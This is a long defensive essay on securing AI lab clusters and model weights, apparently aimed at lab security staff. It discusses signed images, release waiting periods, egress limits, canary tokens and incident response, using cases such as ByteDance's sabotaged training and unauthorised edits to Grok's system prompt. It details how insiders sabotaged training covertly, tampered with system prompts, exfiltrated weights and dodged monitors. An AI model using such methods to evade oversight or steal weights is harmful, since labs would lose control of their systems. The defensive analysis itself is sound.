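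An earlier press account of the incident involves a similar gap. *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024) relays a report by the news outlet Jiemian that the intern had exploited a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face to put destructive code into shared models. Some model file formats can run code when loaded, so a cluster that verifies every image will still run that code unless it also checks model files. ByteDance said the incident did not affect its online services or commercial projects, and that reports of 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

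The altered PyTorch file is the only item on the list where signed images could have helped a lot, though not at admission. From May to July 2024, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts to find out why a large video model kept failing. One machine in a hundred would fail, then work normally when tested alone. One of the scripts the company later found in the intern's storage made a process skip a synchronisation step with a probability between 1 in 262,144 and about 1 in 2 million. At one such step per second, the higher probability gives a failure about every three days. The other machines then wait for the missing one until the job times out, much as they would after a network fault.

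On 30 July an engineer inspected the container environment of one suspect machine and found that a PyTorch file had changed. The file decides which training examples go to which processor, and the new version used the machine's clock to decide. Login records for the period showed only one person besides the machine's owners, an intern, who said when asked that they had logged in to study the code.

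The colleagues allege that another script restored each altered file's modification date so that audits would not notice the change. The file's hash would still have been different. If the team had started its jobs from signed images, anyone could have compared the hash of every installed file on every machine with the original in the image within minutes. But the engineers would have had to suspect tampering first, and they suspected hardware. The former colleagues also say the intern sat in the daily meetings where the engineers discussed what to examine next.

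Colleagues evaluated the intern's image generator on an internal chat server and liked the pictures. They say they later found that the pictures came from PixArt, and that the intern had packaged the demonstration as a compiled program so that nobody could read its code. A signature alone would have shown only that the intern had released the package. Google's requirement that a container image be traceable to readable source would have kept the package off the cluster, or made the intern submit source that a colleague could read.

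A signed-image rule would not have prevented the interference the intern admits either, because the program used whatever access an intern had to other people's jobs. The intern would have had to submit the program as a job, with its source on record, only if ByteDance had also closed off direct logins.

Another case in Beijing involved no image. An algorithm engineer's company had moved his department to a new cluster and told staff that they no longer had permission to use the old one, and all of them, including the engineer, acknowledged the message. On 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old cluster with an account the company had not closed, opened a folder belonging to its AI games department, typed a command to delete everything in it and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer. It affected about 89 terabytes, including the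 department's models and training data, according to *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), from the technology site ITHome (IT之家). He was jailed for five years and ten months, and his appeal failed in June 2026.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice in 2025 blamed individual employees or unauthorised edits for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. In February, users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

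At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X, and the account began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the next day that the change had circumvented its code review process for prompts. It promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub.

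An ordinary signed-image rule would probably not have applied to either change. A prompt is text that the serving program reads, and companies usually store it outside the image so that they can edit it without a new build. Editing it there doesn't change the image's digest. Google's rule goes further by requiring configuration to go through the same review and submission as code. If xAI had enforced an equivalent rule when it deployed prompts, the May edit would have needed a reviewer or a visible override. Even this fails if the program fetches its prompt from a database while running, in which case the program would have to verify a signature on the prompt each time it loads one.

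Publishing the prompts is useful, but a reader of the GitHub page cannot tell whether the account on X uses the published text. Confirming this again requires a check inside the serving program.

In July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI attributed this to an update to code upstream of the bot. The update was live for about 16 hours, and xAI did not describe it as unauthorised. If the right people had approved it, no rule about signatures or review records would have stopped it.

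### What labs and advisers ask for

Google's system is the most fully documented, and its strength comes from linking code to the data it can read. Each Borg job runs under a service identity, and other Google services check that identity to decide what data to give the job. Borg's central controller issues the cryptographic credentials that prove the identity, but only after checking that the job meets the identity's policy. If a job fails the check, Borg issues no credentials and does not start it. Because the policy depends on the identity, the same program can run under a loose policy in a test and a strict one when it has access to user data.

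Google does this on a very large scale, launching more than four billion containers a week. But it publishes no figures on attacks that the check has stopped, so the check's benefits against insiders are inferred from its design. Google also acknowledges that services can opt out of enforcement at startup if they give an adequate reason, and that it often lacks the same review controls for every change outside developers made to the open-source code it imports.

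OpenAI's 2024 description of its research infrastructure includes a narrower version of the same idea. OpenAI requires several people to approve a merge to the branch it deploys infrastructure from, and it restricts who can create or trigger the deployment pipelines. These rules cover the infrastructure researchers use, and they don't show how strictly OpenAI checks the researchers' own experiments.

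When Anthropic tightened its security for a new model in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights, stricter change management, and allowlists that limit which programs can run on employees' computers. The allowlists resemble a signed-image rule, but they apply to laptops, where they would make it harder for malware to take over the researcher's machine. Anthropic's policy that month explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers this level of security had to stop.

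*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report's leading recommendations, which concern access more than code, are to keep copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people read them, harden the interfaces through which programs use them, and run an insider-threat programme. A hardened interface still depends on a signed-image rule or something like it, since anyone who can replace the interface's code can remove the hardening.

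### What the rule is worth

Google's *Deploy only what you trust* introduced a commercial version of such a rule for cloud customers. It argues for the rule on the grounds that most deployment systems check only who is making the request, so someone with the right to deploy can skip every test, out of malice or haste. Google also describes its internal rule as protection against malicious employees, stolen accounts and access granted by mistake. The rule can help even if a defender doesn't know which of these is happening.

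One objection to a signed-image rule is that it does least against the people who can do the most harm. An administrator of the signing service can sign a malicious image directly, and a patient engineer can get malicious code signed through the normal process if a trusting colleague approves it. Managers who see a dashboard reporting 100% of images as signed may wrongly believe they have dealt with the insider threat.

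To weigh these arguments, suppose that 500 people can start jobs next to the weights, that five more administer the builder, and that each has a 0.2% chance per year of turning malicious or losing an account to an attacker. Suppose also that each malicious person or attacker tries once to run harmful code. These figures are invented, and only the differences between rows matter.

| Arrangement | Chance per year that harmful code runs next to the weights |
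|---|---|
| No signed-image rule, however good the review | 64% |
| Rule covers images but not commands | 64% |
| Rule covers images and commands; review stops half of harmful changes | 40% |
| The same, but review stops 90% | 10% |
| The same, with attackers concentrating on administrators, whose risk rises to 2% each | 18% |
| No rule, but only 50 people can start such jobs | 10% |
| Only 50 people, with the rule and 90% review | 2% |

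The strongest argument for signing is that it makes review effective against theft. Without a signed-image rule, an attacker can skip review, so spending more on it gives no protection. With a rule that also covers commands, raising review's catch rate from 50% to 90% cuts the risk by three quarters. Independent rebuilding and lists of bad digests also depend on the rule, because they achieve nothing on a cluster that will run any image.

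The objection also still holds after the calculation. A lab in the second row could sign every image, pass an audit and be no better protected against its own staff. Once review is good, the five administrators account for about as much of the risk as everyone else combined, if attackers turn to them. That is a reason to work on the signing service next, but not to drop the signed-image rule that pushed attackers there.

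The table also supports RAND's advice. Cutting the number of people from 500 to 50 does as much as the rule with very good review, and a lab can do it in an afternoon if it is willing to inconvenience its researchers. The table leaves out what happens after the code runs, when signatures help a lab trace the affected jobs, as they helped the xz project trace Jia Tan's archives.

A lab can find out which row it is in by giving a tester an ordinary researcher's account and a week to run an unreviewed script next to a dummy set of weights. The tester should try a home-made image, a signed image started with a different command, a notebook, a login to someone else's running job, a file on the shared drive and a model file that runs code when loaded. If any of these works, the lab should assume it would work from any researcher's account.

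## Limiting the damage when signed code is malicious

A lab can block all of the tester's attempts and still admit a malicious image, because an intruder may control the builder (premise 3) or a colleague may approve a planted flaw (premise 5). The harm then depends on what the image can reach and how long it runs before somebody notices. In four well-known attacks, people took between half an hour and most of a year to notice.

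| Attack | Time from first malicious release to discovery | What gave it away | Would a seven-day wait before installing have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codecov | 60 days | A customer compared a hash | No |
| SolarWinds | More than eight months | FireEye, a security company that used Orion, investigated a break-in of its own | No |
| xz-utils | 33 days | Slow logins | No |
| TanStack | 20 to 30 minutes | Outside researchers spotted the packages | Yes |

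Nobody found any of these attacks by verifying a signature. The hash comparison at Codecov came closest, and in the other three cases the signatures were valid. The TanStack figure is a range because InfoQ (2026) reports discovery roughly 20 minutes after publication, while TanStack's own times suggest 30.

### What a job can reach

In the earlier example, any job that used the data-loading image could read the model weights, although loading data doesn't require them. The lab can run the loader as a separate job with its own identity that can read only the training data. Malicious code in the loader could then corrupt the data but not copy the model. Programs that train or evaluate the model still have to load the weights.

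Kubernetes by default gives each job a token for the cluster's control interface, which most training jobs never use. Researchers often add cloud keys for convenience. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) describes a worm that exploited such credentials. It spread through npm on 4 August 2026, collected npm, GitHub, Amazon cloud and Kubernetes credentials from infected machines, and used them to republish its victims' packages with the worm inside. A token that expires after ten minutes and opens one storage folder would have been much less useful for this.

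Kubernetes also lets a job contact any address the cluster can reach, unless an administrator sets a list of permitted destinations. For a training job, the list might include the lab's storage, the other machines in the run and a logging server. A list of forbidden destinations is much weaker. ChainDrop looked up the address of its operators' server in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, so defenders had no fixed address to block.

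A list of permitted destinations can also be too generous. ChainDrop's first stage downloaded a genuine copy of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from GitHub and used it to run the rest of the worm. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the stolen credentials went to a public GitHub repository, though Likhith observed them going to another server. A list that included GitHub would have allowed the download and possibly the theft. A lab can keep internal copies of the packages its jobs need and leave GitHub off the list.

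Limiting how much data a job can send out of the cluster helps protect model weights, which are large, but not passwords, which can be sent out within a second. If a model takes up 1 terabyte and a job may send only 1 gigabyte an hour, stealing the model takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Storing each weight with a quarter of the digits would cut this to about ten days but make the model somewhat worse.

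Access checks don't stop an insider whose work requires the weights. Someone who studies a model's internals has to load them and may have good reason to save altered copies. If the insider can also download results to a laptop, they can take the weights out in a results folder without the job ever contacting an outside address. The volume limit therefore has to cover downloads from storage too, though this only slows the theft.

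### Waiting before installing a new version

A minimum release age makes an installer ignore versions younger than a set number of days. The installer reads publication times from the registry and picks the newest version that is old enough. With a seven-day setting, OpenAI's signing workflow would have skipped the malicious Axios release, which was on npm for less than three hours.

Automated builds can pick up a bad release almost at once. The attackers published the first malicious TanStack packages at 19:20:39 UTC, according to Security Boulevard (2026). Grafana Labs reports that malicious code first appeared on its build machines at 19:21.

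The software engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had windows of opportunity shorter than a week, as Nesbitt (2026) reports in a survey of waiting-period settings. The true share is probably lower, because the sample could include only attacks that somebody had found.

The wait fails when nobody finds the malware in time. A lab that took xz-utils from the project's release page with a 30-day wait would have installed version 5.6.0 on 25 March 2024, three days before Freund's warning. According to *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026), attackers behind the MALFEX campaign have published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023, with 40,000 downloads in all. An attacker who expects a seven-day wait can also write code that does nothing for the first eight days. Scanners can still read dormant code,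 but only people who look for it will notice it. The wait would not have applied to Codecov's script, which had no versions to choose between.

Waiting also delays security fixes. insanitybit (2025), a blogger sceptical of the whole idea, argues that organisations often cannot accept that delay. npm's change list includes a warning for when the setting blocks a security fix and an option to exempt particular packages. A lab needs both, but an attacker would want to edit the exemption list, so changes to it should need review.

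Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns rely on other people installing the package first and getting hacked. That is true of some attacks, but automated scanners can catch others by examining a package as soon as it appears, without anyone having to be hacked first. StepSecurity, Likhith's company, flagged the ChainDrop releases within minutes. Scanners do miss some malware, however. In September 2026 the security company Aikido found four new npm releases containing a worm that researchers had already documented, and npm's own scanning had missed them (Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

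Few projects use the setting. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, looked at 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies. By the end of April 2026, 135 had adopted its waiting period, most commonly seven days. Another repository had misspelled the setting's name, so its four-day wait never took effect. The study did not measure whether waiting prevented any attacks.

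Defaults probably matter more than persuasion here. Robert, who compared the package managers' release dates, notes that pnpm has held back versions less than 24 hours old by default since April 2026. npm added the option in February but left it off.

The lab's own code has no waiting period, so a flaw that an engineer plants in the lab's repository can be in an image the same afternoon.

### GitHub's and npm's changes in 2026

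Between March and July 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, changed several defaults that attackers had relied on. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) summarises these changes, and GitHub made another in October.

| Change | Attack it addresses | Does it apply without action by the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that outsiders can trigger may read the shared cache but not write to it | The poisoned cache at TanStack | Yes |
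| GitHub's standard download step no longer fetches a stranger's code into a privileged job | The pull request that began the TanStack attack | Yes |
| npm 12 does not run packages' install scripts, or fetch packages from Git or web addresses, without permission | Malware that runs during installation | Yes, after upgrading |
| Dependabot waits three days before proposing a new version | Automatic adoption of a bad release | Yes |
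| Important npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of e-mail address or use of a recovery code | Account takeover | Yes |
| Staged publishing holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor | Publishing through a hijacked workflow | No |
| A new trusted-publishing setup expires unless the project publishes with it within 48 hours | Takeover of an abandoned repository name | Yes |

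The first two would have blocked the route into TanStack. Install scripts are a more general problem because they run with the user's permissions and can read SSH keys and cloud credentials, as GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* explains. Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, points out that npm 12 prints a warning when it skips a script and lets the installation finish. This makes upgrading easier, but a package that needs its script may fail later.

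The October change fixed a flaw in trusted publishing. When a maintainer approved a repository as a publisher, npm stored only the repository's name until the first release, then tied the approval to GitHub's permanent ID for that repository. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository before then, a stranger could register the old name and publish the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that Bloom Security told GitHub about the flaw on 6 June. A lab whose admission policy identifies repositories by name should check for the same weakness, since an employee might be able to recreate a deleted repository.

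There is little evidence that the changes worked. ChainDrop struck 27 days after npm 12 came out and infected 444 packages in under four hours, more than twice as many as the worm that began at TanStack. It ran through an install script, which means many machines were evidently still running those scripts. Upgrading may have protected others, but showing that would take a count of victims by npm version. This time the attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account instead of poisoning a cache. They pushed to the main branch and let the project's own workflow publish the result with valid provenance. That is consistent with GitHub having closed the old route, but the attackers may not have needed it once they had the account.

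Staged publishing would probably have stopped the first 11 packages. The attackers released them without an npm token, so they may not have had the maintainer's second factor for npm. InfoQ reports that staged publishing is still optional and that projects have adopted it unevenly.

The Hacker News commenter lrvick argued that all these delays avoid the real remedy, which is for authors to sign their own packages. Another commenter, acdha, replied that a compromised build system will "merrily sign the compromised packages as well". Each is right about different attacks. The malicious ChainDrop commits carried the maintainer's name but no signature, which suggests that the attackers did not have the maintainer's signing key. Requiring author signatures might therefore have stopped them. It would not have stopped the malicious xz-utils releases, because Jia Tan signed them as an author.

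### Events that do not fit

A monitor can catch a malicious release without identifying malware by detecting an event that should never happen, such as a failed run publishing packages. At TanStack, the first such run ended at 19:20:47, eight seconds after its packages appeared. An alarm at that point would have been too late to prevent the first wave, but it would have come about five and a half minutes before the second wave and at least 20 minutes before an outsider's report.

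ChainDrop's runs succeeded, so that alarm would have stayed silent. But the attackers left other oddities in the repository of keyv, the first package they compromised:

- The commits named the maintainer as author but had no signature.
- One commit added a test asserting that the new install script ought to exist, and another deleted the test 21 minutes later.
- A change to the release script let a file in the repository override a setting that the project had deliberately kept outside it.
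- The published package differed from the previous release candidate in three files, and two of those were new.

The last of these is the easiest to check automatically. A rule that flags any release that adds an install script would have caught keyv, and it leaves little to review because few packages add one.

A canary token is a fake credential that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it triggers an alarm. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) describes how an alert from one of the company's thousands of canary tokens on 26 April 2025 led its team to a newly enabled workflow that was leaking real tokens.

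Inside a lab, the equivalent is to record what each image normally does and flag departures, such as a data-loading job opening the weights or contacting a machine outside the training run. This works well for jobs that do the same thing every day, such as serving a model to customers, but badly for research. If each of 500 researchers does something unusual once a month, the lab gets about 17 alarms a day, nearly all of them for harmless activity.

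An insider whose job requires the model weights can stay below any threshold for unusual access, because loading the model is part of their normal work. Monitoring can still catch the insider moving a copy somewhere new, but an insider who knows where the canaries are will avoid them.

### Nine days on one builder

When someone finds a malicious image, provenance helps the lab find the others. Suppose the lab has two builders. Builder A makes 60 images a day and builder B makes 40. One signing service signs all of them with one key, and the cluster accepts images up to 90 days old, so it would accept 9,000. On 15 June the lab discovers that an intruder controlled builder A from 1 to 9 June.

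The inventory then looks like this:

1. Builder A made 540 images in those nine days.
2. Another 45 images, made later or on builder B, used one of the 540 as a base or copied files from it. That makes 585 suspect images and 8,415 others.
3. The cluster is running 1,300 jobs, of which 70 started from suspect images. Eleven of the 70 can read the weights.
4. A further 2,100 jobs ran suspect images and have already finished.

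The obvious reaction is to delete the signing key from the admission policy, but this is a poor fit for the problem.

| Action | 585 suspect images | 8,415 other images | 70 running jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the signing key | Cluster refuses them | Cluster refuses them too | Keep running |
| Refuse images that builder A made from 1 to 9 June | Cluster refuses 540 and accepts 45 | No effect | Keep running |
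| Refuse the 585 digests | Cluster refuses them | No effect | Keep running |
| Stop every job whose image is on the list | No effect on new jobs | No effect | Stop |

The lab should refuse the 585 digests and stop the 70 jobs, starting with the 11 next to the weights. Before stopping the jobs, it should cut their network access and save a copy of their memory, which may be the only record of what the intruder's code did. Deleting the key would block more than 14 good images for every suspect one, and those 11 jobs would keep running because the cluster checks a signature only when a job starts.

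If builder A had held the signing key itself, the lab would have to delete the key as well and re-sign the 8,415 others.

The list of 540 should not come from builder A's provenance alone, because an intruder in the builder's control plane could have recorded false dates or the wrong commit. The signing service is a separate system, so its log of which builder requested each signature is better evidence. The starting date is also a guess. At SolarWinds, the earliest suspicious activity came about five months before the intruders began inserting their backdoor. Each extra day the lab goes back adds 60 images, plus whatever other teams built on them.

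Next, builder B rebuilds the suspect images that people still need, starting with the base images. If the images are reproducible, the lab can also compare digests to find which ones the intruder altered.

If premise 5 failed, a rebuild would only reproduce the flaw. The lab has to search by commit for every image whose source history includes the bad change, and remove the change before rebuilding anything. For a bad dependency, it searches the lockfiles saved with each commit. The public record can provide a starting point for the search. The provenance for the malicious keyv release lists the workflow, tag, exact commit and run number, which let investigators connect the package to the attackers' commit on the day of the attack.

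All of this starts from a commit or image known to be malicious. An insider who uses an approved program to copy the weights, through access the job legitimately has, leaves no such commit or image. The cluster's logs may show who loaded the weights, but in a research team that could be 50 people.

### The credential that Grafana Labs missed

The 2,100 finished jobs are the part of the inventory a lab is most likely to neglect, but any credentials those jobs held may still work. Grafana Labs learned this after the TanStack attack and published a review of its mistake in June 2026.

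The company detected the malicious code on 11 May, the day it ran, and replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken. It missed one. Grafana Labs (2026) had explained in a May update that its team had examined a particular GitHub workflow and wrongly concluded that the malware had not affected it. The attack and the clean-up lasted just over six days:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
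| 11 May, 19:21 | Malware runs on the build machines; Grafana Labs replaces credentials |
| 14 May, 07:21 | The attacker makes a first commit, using the missed credential |
| 14 May, 13:28 | The attacker begins copying repositories |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The attacker publishes a ransom demand |
| 16 May, 08:30 | The security team learns of the demand |
| 16 May, 19:33 | The team has suspended or replaced all credentials it knows to be affected |
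| 17 May, 23:23 | The team confirms the same for the last credential the attacker might have reached |

The attacker copied the company's entire collection of repositories. Grafana Labs refused to pay.

The company's first response began within hours but failed because it replaced only the credentials that the evidence pointed to. On 16 May it switched to a wider rule and suspended every GitHub application. That same week, OpenAI used a wider rule from the start and replaced all credentials in the affected repositories, although it had confirmed the theft of only a few. It is safer to replace every credential the malicious job could have read. That list is longer and replacing everything on it is more disruptive, but the lab can draw it up from the job's permissions without knowing what the malware did. Narrow permissions therefore also shorten the clean-up.

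ChainDrop installs a watcher that runs the attackers' code when somebody revokes the stolen GitHub token, so Likhith advises removing the watcher before revoking the token.

The later work was much larger than the first response. Grafana Labs froze non-critical changes for eight days, audited 280 GitHub applications, scanned 1,200 repositories, and carried out 2,300 reviews on one critical repository alone. It reopened each repository only after fully reviewing it and moving it to short-lived credentials that a central service issues for one narrow purpose.

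A lab that had lost only credentials could refuse the digests, replace the tokens and end up reasonably secure. But it can't revoke a copy of its model weights. If one of the 11 jobs sent the model to an outside server on 3 June, taking those steps on 15 June does nothing about that copy, and the lab can best use its network logs to find out whether the copy exists.
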